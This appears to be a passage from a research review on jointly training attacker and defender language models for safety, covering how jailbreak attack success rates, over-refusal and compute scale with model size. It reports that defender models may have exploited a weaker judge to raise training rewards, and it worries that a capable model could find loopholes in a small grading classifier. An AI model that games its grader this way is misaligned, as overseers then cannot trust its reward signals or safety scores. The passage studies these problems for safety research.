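Self-RedTeam's safety gains on fixed prompts grew with model size. ASR on WildJailbreak fell by a relative 38% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 43% in the 7-billion one and 50% in the 14-billion one. In the multi-turn results, however, the smallest model improved most. MAGIC reduced ASR more in its larger Qwen model, but that model lost more compliance. Three sizes from one family are too few to predict results for a model many times larger.

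A more capable attacker might help with over-refusal. Paulus and colleagues suggest that AdvGame's Llama model refused more harmless prompts that look harmful than its Qwen model did because the Llama attacker covered a narrower range of harmless prompts. If they are right, larger attackers would train defenders better. Wen and colleagues also found that how well their attacker explores depends heavily on its capacity and on the examples it first learns from.

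The judge may be a bigger obstacle. WildGuard has 7 billion parameters, about as many as the models it graded. AdvGame used judges with 32 and 70 billion parameters for defenders with 7 and 8 billion. When Paulus and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, training rewards rose. They suspect the models were exploiting the weaker judge, but a more lenient judge would also give higher rewards. Still, a developer training its most capable model has no larger model to use as the judge, and a small classifier would be grading replies from a model much better than itself at finding loopholes.

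Larger models may also make fewer errors without advice, which leaves less for an adviser to fix. When errors are very rare, a developer would need to make needless revisions rarer or less damaging for advice to help.

Training compute is less of a barrier. Each Self-RedTeam experiment took roughly two to four hours on four H200 GPUs, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours. AdvGame's runs used 16 H200s for up to 48 hours, or up to 768 GPU-hours. If compute rose in proportion to model size, a Self-RedTeam run on a model a hundred times larger would need about 800 to 1,600 GPU-hours, which is small for a leading developer. WaltzRL would use more compute after training than during it, because it runs a second model for every user.

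Public results from leading developers don't yet show whether the gains from joint training hold for larger models. Scale AI's leaderboard measures both harmful answers and refusals for current models, but its scores can't show whether joint training contributed to them. OpenAI trained only one answering model in its safe-completion work. Meta researchers worked on WaltzRL and AdvGame, but they trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.
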